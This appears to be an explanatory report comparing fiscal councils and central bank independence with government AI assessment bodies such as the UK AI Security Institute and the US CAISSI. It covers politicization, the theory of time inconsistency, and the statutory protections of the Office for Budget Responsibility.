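# Fiscal Councils and Central Bank Independence as Models for AI Risk Assessment Bodies

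## Fiscal councils, independent central banks and government AI assessors

A fiscal council, also called an independent fiscal institution, is a publicly funded, non-partisan body that forecasts a country's public finances or checks the government's own forecasts. A central bank manages a country's money, mainly by setting interest rates, and central bank independence is its freedom to set them to meet a goal set by law, without government instruction. An AI assessor is a newer kind of government body that tests AI models and reports on their risks but does not license or punish their developers. The two main examples are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and a small testing centre in the US Commerce Department that has changed its name twice since 2023. Neither has a founding statute. The OECD's *AI Security Institute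 (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, lists equivalents in Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore.

All of these bodies employ experts whose findings may embarrass the governments that pay them. A finance minister who has promised tax cuts does not welcome a forecast of weak growth, because weak growth reduces tax revenue. A government facing an election would like low interest rates now, even if prices rise faster in two years. A government trying to attract AI companies may not want to read that the newest model helps people break into computer networks. Governments can also prefer alarming findings, since one that has built a diplomatic programme on a warning has some reason to want the warning to stay strong.

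### Politicization and its forms

Politicization means putting pressure on experts, or changing their analysis, to suit those in power. In its crudest form, an official changes "serious risk" to "some risk" before a document is released. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that critics of the US centre worry its findings could be "altered or muted" in deference to the technology industry, but this does not prove that anyone has edited them.

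Delaying or blocking a report is simpler than changing its text. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Trump administration stopped the US centre, then called CAISI, from publishing its assessments of models that June. Because AI develops so quickly, delay does nearly as much damage as a ban. An assessment published six months late describes a product that the public has long been using. Governments can also replace a centre's leader, which affects every later report. Transformer reported that the White House removed the US centre's new director in April 2026 after four days. Budget cuts work more slowly but are easier to defend, since every department faces cuts and no minister has to mention the awkward finding that preceded them.

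Political pressure is hardest to detect when experts censor themselves. An evaluator who has seen a director lose their job within a week may soften her findings without being told to. She can choose a milder adjective, move the worst result to an appendix, or rerun a test until the publication date has passed. Because no politician has intervened, there is no document for a journalist to find. A body with no known scandals may therefore be free of pressure, or may have learned to avoid trouble.

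Some cases are borderline. When the British government renamed the UK AISI in 2025, the institute's parent department announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as McKeon reported in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (2025). Elected ministers can reasonably choose what research to fund, and choosing a topic differs from choosing a result. But dropping a topic also prevents the institute from publishing awkward findings about it.

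Secrecy is the other difficulty. The full results of a test for cyberattack or bioweapons capability may amount to instructions for an attack. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK AISI's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, limited the sharing of results with other countries to what was possible "safely, securely and appropriately". When a report is not published, outsiders cannot easily tell whether scientists withheld it out of caution or politicians withheld it for political reasons. Budget forecasts rarely raise this problem. An early leak can move markets, but there is no good reason to keep a forecast secret permanently.

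### Advising and deciding

Fiscal councils and central banks are often cited together as examples of independent expertise, but they do quite different things. A central bank's committee can change the cost of borrowing without a minister's approval. When it votes to raise the policy rate, commercial banks pay more to borrow from the central bank and earn more on their deposits there, and they pass the change on to mortgages and business loans. Politicians usually still set the goal. In Britain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister) sets the inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet it.

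A fiscal council has influence only because legislators, journalists and lenders read its work and draw conclusions about the government. Its forecasts do not themselves change taxes or spending, and the finance minister can respond by changing the budget, disputing the numbers or ignoring them.

Fiscal councils differ in how much weight their forecasts carry. In *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs who scrutinise the British finance ministry, counted only three national bodies that produce their government's official fiscal forecasts: the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau and the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis. Many other councils publish an alternative to the government's own forecast, which a finance minister can ignore more easily than the official one. Even the OBR does not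 make tax decisions, and it judges the government against targets that the Treasury writes and successive Chancellors have rewritten.

Central banks make decisions while fiscal councils only advise, and this difference affects how far each model applies to AI assessors. The main threat to a body that decides is an order telling it what to decide. For a body that only advises, being prevented from publishing is a greater threat. A central bank that published no analysis would still control interest rates, but a fiscal council that could not publish would lose its only instrument.

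Government AI assessors are advisory bodies. The 2023 founding paper described the UK AISI as "not a regulator", gave it no responsibility for release decisions, and ruled out declaring any system "safe". The institute's evaluations are not pass-or-fail tests. Transformer noted that neither federal officials nor AI companies are legally obliged to listen to the US centre, and cited the export controls that the government put on two models from the developer Anthropic in 2026. The centre had apparently tested the technology only days earlier, but its evaluations seem to have had little effect on an outcome that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders were fighting over.

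A regulator that could stop a release would be more like a central bank, but Britain has none for frontier AI, the most advanced models. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that a government accountable to Parliament must choose which risks society should accept. Its proposal, summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, has three tiers: ministers set the limits, the UK AISI supplies the technical evidence, and a separate statutory regulator enforces the limits, with powers to pause high-risk training or prohibit deployment.

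That division looks a little like the British arrangement for interest rates, in which politicians choose the goal and experts choose the means. But a government can give its central bank a single number, such as 2% inflation, and everyone can later see whether the bank hit it. No such number exists for AI, and the first gap on the MPs' list of ten was the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Someone would have to define the goal before an assessment body could pursue it independently.

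### Three bodies

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the British government's official economic and fiscal forecasts. Parliament established it in law through the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011, and a chair and two other members have executive responsibility for its core work. Twice a year it publishes a five-year forecast. Once a year it also judges whether the government is likely to meet its own fiscal targets, checks the accuracy of its past forecasts, and reports on whether the public finances are sustainable in the longer run. The Chancellor plans the budget around these figures, and MPs and the press use them to scrutinise it.

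The UK AISI began as a ministerial project. Rishi Sunak's government started a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the institute at Britain's AI summit that November (Markson, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, 2023). Its founding document was a policy paper that the Technology Secretary presented to Parliament, not legislation. The institute tests leading models before and after release, researches safeguards, and briefs ministers, officials and allied governments on its findings.

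The AI Security Institute has described itself on its website as a research organisation "in the heart of the UK government", with more than 100 technical staff. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The institute now sits in the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the Prime Minister and cabinet. The Prime Minister moved it there in a reorganisation described in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, and he needed no vote in Parliament on the institute.

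The US centre dates from 2023, and MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reports that it was created by an executive order from President Biden. A president can issue such an order, and a successor can revoke it, without Congress. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency.

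The centre's staff test models for national security risks, especially in cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. When CAISI announced new agreements in May 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The results go mainly to other parts of the government and to the developers. The task list that MeriTalk reprinted also includes defending American technology against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome, so the same small staff is expected to look for problems in American models while representing their developers' interests abroad.

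### Four protections, in law and in practice

A body has a statutory footing when an act of the legislature establishes it and sets its duties and powers, so that only the legislature can remove them. A British government would have to pass a bill to abolish the OBR. A government with a solid majority could probably do so, but it would take time and the government would have to argue its case in public. Neither AI assessor began with comparable protection, and a minister or president could close either one by administrative decision.

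Security of tenure means a fixed term of office with limits on early dismissal. A five-year term offers little protection if a minister can end it at any time. The strictest limit is for-cause removal, which allows dismissal only for stated reasons such as misconduct. Britain instead requires the Treasury Committee's consent before the government can dismiss any of the OBR's three leading members.

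A protected budget is funding that the government under assessment cannot easily cut. It may be a multi-year settlement or income that the body earns itself, as central banks do on their assets. A ministerial promise does not qualify. In 2023 ministers promised to keep funding the UK AISI at the Taskforce's level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money, and the government would judge that need.

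A publication right is a legal power or duty to publish findings without ministerial approval. A duty is stronger than a power, because a body with only a power can stop publishing without breaking any rule. The law requires the OBR to report twice a year, so a missing report would be a visible breach.

None of the four covers access to what is being assessed. The OBR has a legal right to the government information it needs, but AI assessors need access to models owned by private companies, which for the UK AISI are mostly foreign. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes access under voluntary agreements, and mentions reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Fixed terms and multi-year budgets in the UK would do little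 to secure access.

The four protections are legal ones, and lawyers and economists distinguish de jure independence (independence in law) from de facto independence (independence in practice). A body can have either without the other. A government can leave a statute unchanged but appoint a loyal friend when the chair's term ends, while a body with no legal protection can speak bluntly for years because its ministers happen to want blunt advice.

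In late November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of AI. He told a committee of MPs that the institute believed, without being certain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records that he asked the institute to publish the letter, which appeared on the government's website on 30 November (AI Security Institute, 2026). The unwelcome message reached the public within about a day, but it came out at the Prime Minister's request and suited him, as he was about to make AI safety the main theme of Britain's G20 presidency. The institute's founding paper gives it no right to publish a letter that he wanted to keep private.

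There is also a serious case for keeping AI assessors close to government. Some of the people in the ABC News story argue that bringing the US centre closer to the White House could win it more prominence and perhaps more money. Transformer described the UK AISI as more influential than its American counterpart and pointed to its staff's close links with government. Officials might ignore an assessor that has strong legal independence. Central banks do not face this trade-off to the same degree, since their decisions take effect whether or not they are close to ministers.

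### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Economic theory can explain why a government would give up a power it could have kept, and under what conditions this works, but a model cannot establish that any real government will keep to the arrangement. Legal texts specify narrower points exactly, such as who may dismiss the chair, who sets the budget, and whether a report needs a minister's signature. Researchers can score these provisions and compare countries, but the scores measure de jure independence, and a government may be ignoring the law.

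Cross-country statistics give more direct evidence of whether protections work. For central banks, researchers usually look at inflation, and for budget forecasts they look at forecast bias, a persistent tendency to err in one direction, measured as the average error. But countries are not assigned their institutions at random. A public that hates inflation may elect governments that keep it low and also create an independent central bank, and the correlation would then be weak evidence of the bank's effect. Fiscal councils are also harder to study because so few of them make the official forecast.

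Case histories can show details that are lost in averages, such as who contacted whom, in what order, and which legal provision held when a government was very angry. They are also a skewed sample, because people rarely write histories of decades in which a minister complained but did nothing.

The record of AI assessors starts only in 2023 and includes no long-standing statutory assessor to compare with those that lack a statute. A more basic obstacle is that their findings have no set date on which they can be checked. Once the actual figures for 2027 are published, anyone can calculate the error in a budget forecast for that year. But if an assessor warns that a model could help an attacker shut down a hospital network and no attack comes, the assessor may have exaggerated, the developer may have fixed the flaw because of the warning, or the attackers may have used something else. Nobody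 can calculate an average error from such cases, so AI assessments cannot yet be tested for bias the way economists test budget forecasts, and that may remain true for a long time.

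## The theory of why governments give up control over decisions and forecasts

In the 1970s, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can end up worse off because it is free to choose the best policy at every moment. This explains why a finance minister would give away decisions on interest rates better than a need for expertise does, since a government can hire economists for advice and still make the decisions itself.

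*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with houses on a flood plain. A government may want nobody to build there and say it will never pay for levees. Builders would stay away if they believed this, but they know the government will find it best to protect the houses once they are up. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up dams and levees. Patents pose the same problem. Once someone has invented a product, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, but a government that cancelled patents after each invention would leave people with little reason to invent.

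Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best plan beforehand but stops being the best after other people have acted on it, even though nobody's goals have changed. The idea helped win Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. The problem can arise even under good rulers. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, noted that the result holds even in a society of identical households, and Kydland and Prescott ruled out short-sightedness as the cause. The government in their analysis weighs the whole future correctly but cannot bind its successors, or itself next year.

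### Inflation with nothing to show for it

Inflation was Kydland and Prescott's main case, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, reduced it to a model small enough to work by hand. The government tries to make a loss, L, as small as possible:

L = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they signed their contracts, and b is the government's gain from each percentage point of unexpected inflation. The term ½π² is the cost of inflation, which rises faster as inflation gets higher. Barro and Gordon also multiply this cost by an adjustable weight, which is set to one here. The term b(π − πᵉ) is the benefit of unexpected inflation.

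Surprise inflation has benefits because people fix wages and interest rates in advance. If workers settle for a 2% raise and prices then rise by 5%, their labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more of it. Governments also gain as borrowers. The US government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, and Barro and Gordon calculated that one percentage point of unexpected inflation would cut the real value of that debt by about $10 billion. The Federal Reserve's revenue from creating money that year was about $8 billion.

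Inflation ends up too high because people form their expectation πᵉ and sign contracts before the government chooses π. The marginal benefit of inflation is then b and its marginal cost is π, so the government raises inflation until π = b, whatever people expected. People can work this out, so they expect πᵉ = b, and there is no surprise and therefore no benefit. The government is left with inflation of b and a loss of ½b², while unemployment is the same as it would have been with stable prices.

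With b = 4%, there are four possible outcomes:

| People expect | Government chooses | Surprise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | +4 | −8 |
| 4% | 4% | 0 | 8 |
| 4% | 0% | −4 | 16 |

The government does best if it promises stable prices and then breaks the promise, which gives a loss of ½ × 16 − 4 × 4 = −8, or a gain of 8. But people who understand its incentives will not keep believing the promise, so the government ends up with 4% inflation that everyone expected and a loss of 8. If it holds prices steady while everyone expects 4% inflation, wages rise faster than prices, firms cut jobs, and the loss doubles to 16. A promise of zero inflation that the government could not break would leave everyone better off.

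Reputation may substitute for a binding promise, since a government faces the same public year after year. Barro and Gordon supposed that people respond to a broken promise by expecting the full 4% inflation for one period, and then trust the government again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation then gains the government 8 this year and loses it 8 next year. Any government that cares even slightly less about next year than this year will break the promise, so nobody believes it. People can believe a promise of somewhat higher inflation. If the government counts next year's losses at a fraction q of this year's, breaking a promise of π* gains it ½(b − π*)² and loses it q(½b² − ½π*²). The lowest credible promise is the one at which the gain equals the loss, π* = b(1 − q)/(1 + q). A patient government with q = 0.9 can hold inflation to about 0.2%. One with q = 0.5 manages only 1.3%, and a government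 that expects to be out of office by next year ends up near 4%.

Kenneth Rogoff, in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, suggested long terms of office for central bank governors so that they would have reason to care about the later effects of their decisions. In this theory, security of tenure therefore serves to make decision-makers patient, apart from any role in protecting them from bullying.

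Bennett McCallum, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, objected in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that economists should not presume central bankers will fall into the trap, since they can see where the temptation leads and resist it. King (2004), in *The Institutions of Monetary Policy*, a lecture he gave as governor of the Bank of England, found this argument attractive but thought it failed to explain why some countries resist the temptation in some periods and others do not.

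*The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (McCallum, 2010) still favours independence, but on simpler grounds. When a central bank cuts interest rates, output and jobs begin to grow within two or three months, while the extra inflation takes a year or two to arrive. A politician with an election in six months will therefore see the benefits before the vote and the costs after it. This argument rests on weaker assumptions than Barro and Gordon's, because it requires politicians to be impatient but does not require the public to be perfectly rational.

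### A stricter banker

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that society appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the worked example, a banker who gives inflation twice the weight that society does chooses 2% inflation where the government would choose 4%. The public knows the banker's preferences and so expects 2%, and society's own loss falls from 8 to 2. A banker who gives inflation four times the weight lowers inflation to 1% and the loss to ½.

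Rogoff showed that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. A banker who cared only about inflation would be best if there were no shocks. But when oil prices jump, prices rise and jobs disappear at the same time, and such a banker would raise interest rates during the slump, making employment swing more than it should. Rogoff's later paper adds the case of a country that has to prepare for war and needs to inflate away part of its debt, where a central bank that refused to help could do great harm.

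Rogoff also described how a legislature would behave under a working arrangement. Congress would sincerely complain that interest rates are too high, because people have already signed their contracts and looser money would help now. It would still reappoint the banker, because his presence keeps expected inflation low for the next year. A government's irritation with its central bank therefore doesn't show that the arrangement has failed.

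In the later model of *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, the banker has ordinary preferences but an unusually low inflation target, equal to the socially best rate minus the inflation bias. If the best rate were 2% and the bias 4 points, the target would be −2%. In theory, this works better than Rogoff's strict banker because it leaves the banker's concern for jobs intact, though a finance minister would probably find such a target hard to announce. Politicians who set a target can also hold the bank to it, and Wilkins (2026), in *Central Bank Independence*, treats hard accountability as part of independence itself.

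### What a forecaster can offer

Little of this applies directly to a fiscal council, which does not set interest rates and cannot create surprise inflation. The case for councils starts from governments' tendency to borrow too much. In *Fiscal Councils*, Roel Beetsma and Xavier Debrun built a model in which a council with no control over policy restrains borrowing by helping the public judge the quality of the government's fiscal policy. In *The political economy of fiscal transparency and independent fiscal councils*, Beetsma, Debrun and Sloof (2017) asked which information helps.

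In this model, governments borrow too much partly because they may lose office. A party that expects to lose would rather spend now and leave its successor to repay. Governments also borrow to look competent. Voters notice a new hospital wing but cannot easily tell whether good management or extra debt paid for it, so the government gets some credit either way. Much as with inflation, voters eventually come to expect this of every government, so nobody gains and the debt remains.

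A government would gain less from borrowing to impress voters if they had better independent information about its competence. Beetsma and colleagues found that clearer information about competence reduces debt when voters choose on competence alone. Clearer information about the debt has no effect. Clearer information about the state of the economy strengthens the incentive to borrow to impress voters, probably because voters who know what the economy allowed will credit any extra services to the government's skill.

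That last finding is awkward for a council best known for its economic forecasts. Beetsma and colleagues suggest that an important role of councils, across all their tasks, is to help voters see more clearly how competent the government is. This is more plausible for a council that checks a government's plans against its own targets than for one that only publishes a growth forecast.

The model also implies that a council can do little when voters choose mainly on ideology, and that a popular government often prefers voters to learn less about its competence because it could lose its lead. Close to 40 councils existed by the end of 2015, three times as many as a decade earlier. Many date from the years after the financial crisis, when governments wanted to look responsible. The journal version, *The political economy of fiscal transparency and independent fiscal councils* (2022), describes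 the political backing for such bodies as inherently fragile.

All of this assumes that readers believe the council. An example with invented numbers shows how much that matters. Suppose the true risk to the public finances, scored in points, varies around a known average with a variance of 4, so it is typically about 2 points above or below. The finance ministry publishes the score itself. Readers suspect that it pushes the score up or down by an amount they cannot see. That amount averages zero, is unrelated to the true risk, and also has a variance of 4.

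The published score then has a variance of 8, of which 4 comes from the true risk. A sensible reader who sees a score 3 points above average should therefore conclude that the risk is about 1.5 points above average, and she recovers half of the variation in the true risk. If the ministry instead always took off exactly 3 points and everyone knew it, she could add 3 back and recover all of the variation. She loses information when she is unsure how much the ministry has shaded the score, while even a large, steady bias does no harm once she knows its size.

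An honest forecaster therefore loses as much as a dishonest one if readers cannot tell them apart. This gives even an honest government a selfish reason to worry, because lenders will discount its good news by half too. If it hands the forecast to a body that it visibly cannot pressure, and the variance of the suspected shading falls from 4 to 1, readers recover four-fifths of the variation. The government can no longer shade the figures in its favor, but people are more likely to believe them.

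### A law that the legislature can repeal

McCallum's second and more damaging objection, in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, was that contracts between a government and its central bank do not remove the temptation to inflate but "merely relocate it". The same objection applies to a law that makes the bank independent. In the worked example, suppose parliament passes such a law, and people believe in it and sign contracts that assume zero inflation. Parliament could then repeal the law, order 4% inflation and collect the gain of 8. Anyone who foresees this will expect 4% from the start, so the law will achieve nothing.

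King agreed that most remedies in the literature only move the problem "one step back", since a later government can fire the banker or rewrite the contract. Unlike two companies with a contract, a society has no outside court to enforce its promises to itself. He cited a recent example from late 2003, when the European Union's finance ministers suspended the disciplinary procedure against France and Germany for excessive deficits, a key part of their own budget pact.

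Defenders of delegation reply that repeal is slow, public and politically damaging. The delay matters because inflation creates extra jobs only when it is a surprise. King credits Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini with the argument that a promise can be credible if repealing it takes longer than wage and loan contracts last. By the time the repeal passes, people have signed new contracts that assume 4% inflation, and the government gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Giordani and Spagnolo's *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* (2001) answered McCallum directly, arguing that political institutions can delay a change in the rules, reduce the gains from it or prevent it altogether. It gave the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. The bank's mandate is in a treaty, which can be changed only if every member state ratifies the change.

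A law can help even if repealing it would not hurt the government very much. Suppose, in the worked example, that the delay and embarrassment of repeal would add 2 to the government's loss. A bank that holds inflation at zero is in danger, because the government would gain 8 from the higher inflation that repeal allows. If the bank holds inflation at 2% instead, it is safe, because a jump from 2% to 4% gains the government only ½ × (4 − 2)² = 2, which the harm from repeal cancels. So even a fairly weak law would halve inflation, though repeal would have to add at least 8 to the government's loss to protect a bank that aimed at zero.

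Rogoff took seriously the view that a central bank is a "mere veil", whose government will overrule it as soon as they truly disagree. He answered that legislatures are slow because some of their members want delay. Surprise inflation helps borrowers at the expense of lenders, so unless the legislature is unanimous, someone will usually be willing to use every procedural right to stall a repeal. The protection therefore depends on politics, and opinion can change. King cited a survey in which 90% of Germans born before 1940 called the control of inflation one of the most important missions of economic policy, compared with 51% of those born from 1950 onwards, who had no memory of hyperinflation or its aftermath.

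The objection is weaker for a fiscal council. A government can abolish its council, but readers will notice and will trust the replacement forecast much less. A government gains from biasing a forecast only if people do not know about the bias. Quiet interference, such as a telephone call before publication, is a bigger danger, and a statute helps if it makes such interference a visible breach.

### Which tasks to hand over

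Time inconsistency explains why a government might want to limit its own discretion, but it affects many policies, and nobody proposes delegating all of them to officials. Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini studied which policies to delegate in two papers titled *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007 and 2008). In their model, politicians want to win the next election, while officials want their profession to think they are able. An official therefore works hardest when people are unsure of her ability, because good results then improve her reputation most. A politician's effort matters less in the same situation, because luck and talent will largely decide the vote.

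Alesina and Tabellini concluded that officials suit technical tasks where ability matters more than effort, and tasks that suffer from time inconsistency or from small, powerful interests with a lot at stake. Politicians suit tasks where the public's preferences may shift, or where a good decision means compensating the losers. Setting interest rates mostly suits officials, while budgets involve both kinds of task. Deciding whom to tax creates winners and losers, so it belongs with politicians, but estimating how much a tax will raise is technical work. A fiscal council that forecasts and leaves tax decisions to the minister closely matches this division. Alesina and Tabellini also warned that politicians, if left to choose, will not delegate the tasks that society would want them to, and will hold on to redistribution in particular.

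There is little in either paper about whether voters should accept such a transfer of power. *In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts* (2024) describes the economic basis of independence as solid and its political foundation as fragile, "because central banks are unelected power". Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, examined the problem in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). He would shield an agency from everyday politics only if legislators can state its goal clearly enough to monitor it, the public's preferences about that goal are fairly settled, and politicians struggle to keep their own promises in the area. Outside experts must also expect the agency's tools to work. The agency must not make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about a society's values, which Tucker reserves for elected officials.

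Setting interest rates meets Tucker's conditions fairly well. Legislators can monitor an inflation target easily, because new figures arrive often enough for the bank to explain a miss while people still remember the decision. Wilkins contrasts this with financial stability, where success often means a crisis that never happened. AI testing looks closer to that case. The condition about winners and losers is the hardest for rate-setting to meet, because higher rates hurt people with mortgages and help savers. Wilkins also notes that large purchases of government bonds can stray into fiscal policy. The conditions fit ordinary rate-setting better than they fit a central bank's emergency measures.

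Budget forecasts pass most of Tucker's tests more easily. The goal is accuracy, outsiders can check it later, and governments have trouble keeping a promise not to make their own forecasts too optimistic. But a forecaster does not strictly need to pass the tests, because it makes no policy decisions. Tucker did not think expertise was enough to justify insulated power, since a minister can take expert advice in public and still make the decision. A fiscal council is more or less an institution for giving that kind of advice.

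Tucker also required democratic legitimacy, which a well-chosen task does not provide by itself. An elected legislature has to delegate the task after public debate, through a law that sets the agency's purpose, powers and limits. The agency then has to publish the principles it works by, give legislators enough information to judge it, and know in advance who will decide what in an emergency. The legislature must also be able to take the power back. McCallum saw that ability as the flaw in every promise of independence, but a democracy could hardly do without it. King gave another reason to keep it, arguing that because nobody can foresee every situation a central bank will face, a society would be unwise to bind itself forever even if it could.

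## What the laws say about mandate, tenure, money and publication

Parliament set out the OBR's purpose, powers and limits in the first part of the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, as Tucker would require. That part has ten original sections, two later additions and a schedule, but it leaves out several of the OBR's best-known protections. On its website the OBR lists three other governing documents: a Charter for Budget Responsibility, a framework document, and a memorandum of understanding with the departments that supply its data. Amending the Act takes another act of Parliament, but the Treasury can change the Charter with one vote in the House of Commons and the other two documents with no vote.

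### Forecasts and reports

Section 4 makes it the OBR's main duty "to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances", and also requires the twice-yearly forecasts and the yearly assessments. Each report must explain its main assumptions and risks, so readers can trace a figure back to the judgement behind it.

Section 8 requires the OBR to publish these reports, lay them before Parliament and send the Treasury a copy. No provision lets a minister approve, amend or withhold the text. The Treasury sees some reports early under the memorandum of understanding. It received the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) two working days before publication, which is long enough to prepare a reply.

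Ministers have more influence over timing. Section 5 gives the OBR "complete discretion" in how it does its main duty, but section 6 lets the Treasury put guidance in the Charter, including on when to prepare forecasts, and the OBR has to follow it. The guidance may not cover methods, so a Chancellor who thinks the OBR is too pessimistic about productivity cannot lawfully change its model. He can change its forecast timetable if he publishes a draft of the revised Charter 28 days ahead and wins a Commons vote.

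Since 2024, Parliament has strengthened these duties once and loosened them once. The Budget Responsibility Act 2024 added section 4A, known as the fiscal lock, after a 2022 package of tax cuts went ahead without an OBR forecast. Before a minister announces a large tax or spending measure to the Commons, the Treasury must now ask the OBR for a forecast that includes it. If the Treasury fails to ask, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and produce its own costing.

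HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026) defines "large" as at least 1% of GDP in any year of the forecast, or about £30 billion in an economy of £3 trillion. Costs and savings count separately, so a £35 billion tax cut would trigger the lock even if the Chancellor paid for all of it with tax rises. Emergency measures that will end within two years are exempt, though the OBR can still act if it reasonably disagrees that there is an emergency. Because the Act leaves the threshold to the Charter, a future Chancellor could raise it to 3% without a new law.

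The 2011 Act originally required the OBR to assess progress towards the fiscal targets at least twice a year, but section 254 of the Finance Act 2026 cut this to once. The ministerial statement in UK Parliament's *Draft Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026) explained that the government wanted only one major budget a year and that the International Monetary Fund had recommended the change. This is a respectable argument, and the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) welcomed the extra room for discussing risks in its March 2026 forecast. But the government still removed a legal check on itself, and it needed only one section of a finance act to do so.

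### What the OBR may examine

Section 9 gives the OBR a right to government information and lets it require the officials who hold that information to explain it. Without this right, a forecaster would depend on the tax authority's goodwill to learn, for example, how much income tax came in last month. The right covers only information that ministers and departments hold, and it is subject to other laws on disclosure, such as those that protect individual taxpayers. Section 9 sets no penalty for a department that refuses.

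Under Section 5, the OBR must also take account of government policy and "may not consider what the effect of any alternative policies would be". It therefore has to base its forecasts on stated policy even when few people expect that policy to last. Year after year, Chancellors planned a rise in fuel duty and then cancelled it, and the OBR had to include the revenue in its forecasts each time.

The ban also covers the plans of opposition parties. In 2010 the Treasury Committee wanted the OBR to be free to examine them, as Robert Chote, its first permanent chair, had proposed. HM Treasury refused in its *Government response to the House of Commons Treasury Committee 4th Report* (2010), arguing that policy is a matter for ministers and that the OBR's staff are civil servants, who must stay politically impartial. The restriction keeps the OBR out of election campaigns, but it also leaves voters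 without an OBR assessment of rival plans to compare with the Chancellor's. This is a loss in the model of Beetsma and colleagues, where a council helps by showing voters how competent their government is.

The Act does not require the Chancellor to use the OBR's forecasts. They are official because the Treasury adopted them in the Charter, where it also keeps the right to disagree with them and explain why to Parliament. The 2010 committee had advised against a legal requirement. It thought a government's freedom to reject the forecasts would discourage the OBR from excessive pessimism, though it expected that rejecting them would severely damage the OBR.

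### Appointment and dismissal

The Chancellor appoints the three members of the Budget Responsibility Committee, which leads the OBR, and the Treasury Committee must consent to each appointment. According to the Treasury Committee, George Osborne, the Chancellor who set up the OBR, included this veto so that nobody could doubt the OBR's independence. Members serve five-year terms and may serve no more than two.

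The Chancellor can dismiss one of the three only on a ground listed in Schedule 1 and with the Treasury Committee's consent. The list covers bankruptcy, misconduct, more than three months' absence from meetings without permission, breach of the terms of appointment, and being otherwise "unable, unfit or unwilling" to do the job. It does not include producing an unwelcome forecast, but the last ground is open to broad interpretation. The Chancellor also writes many of the terms of appointment, so he could in principle draft a term and then dismiss someone for breaking it. The main obstacle to that is the need for the committee's consent.

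The OBR nominates at least two of its non-executive members and the Chancellor appoints them, for up to five years at a time. They must report each year on whether the OBR was able to work with complete discretion, and commission an outside review of its work at least once every five years. The Chancellor needs a listed reason to dismiss them but does not need MPs' consent, so they are easier to remove than the people they watch over. The 2010 committee also wanted them to have a duty to warn MPs of any threat to the OBR's independence. HM Treasury agreed that they should give such warnings but chose to rely on "their personal integrity as public servants" instead of putting the duty into law.

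The weakness of a renewable term is that a chair who wants a second one needs the Chancellor to reappoint her. MPs can block his candidate but cannot make him reappoint her. The same Act avoids this problem for the Comptroller and Auditor General, the head of the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. He serves a single ten-year term, and only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can lead to his removal.

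### The budget

Funding is the weakest part of the OBR's legal protection. Under Schedule 1 of the 2011 Act, the Treasury "may" pay the OBR whatever it "considers appropriate", at such times and on such conditions as it thinks fit. The Act sets no minimum or multi-year settlement and gives Parliament no special role, so the Treasury, whose plans the OBR judges, also decides how many economists the OBR can afford.

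The second part of the same Act gives the National Audit Office a much better arrangement. The office and its head estimate how much money they need and send the estimate to the Public Accounts Commission, a group of MPs. The commission reviews the estimate, on which the Treasury can only advise, and lays it before the Commons with any changes it thinks right.

In 2010 the Treasury Committee suggested that a review within five years should consider something similar for the OBR. The government replied that the OBR had to answer to the Chancellor as well as to Parliament because it produces the government's official forecast, and declined to write a special review into the law. It also rejected the committee's preferred structure, a separate department without a minister, as too expensive for an organisation of around 20 people. Instead it agreed three safeguards with the OBR's chair: a budget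 covering several years, a separate line in the Treasury's spending estimate, and the right to send Parliament a memorandum of its own.

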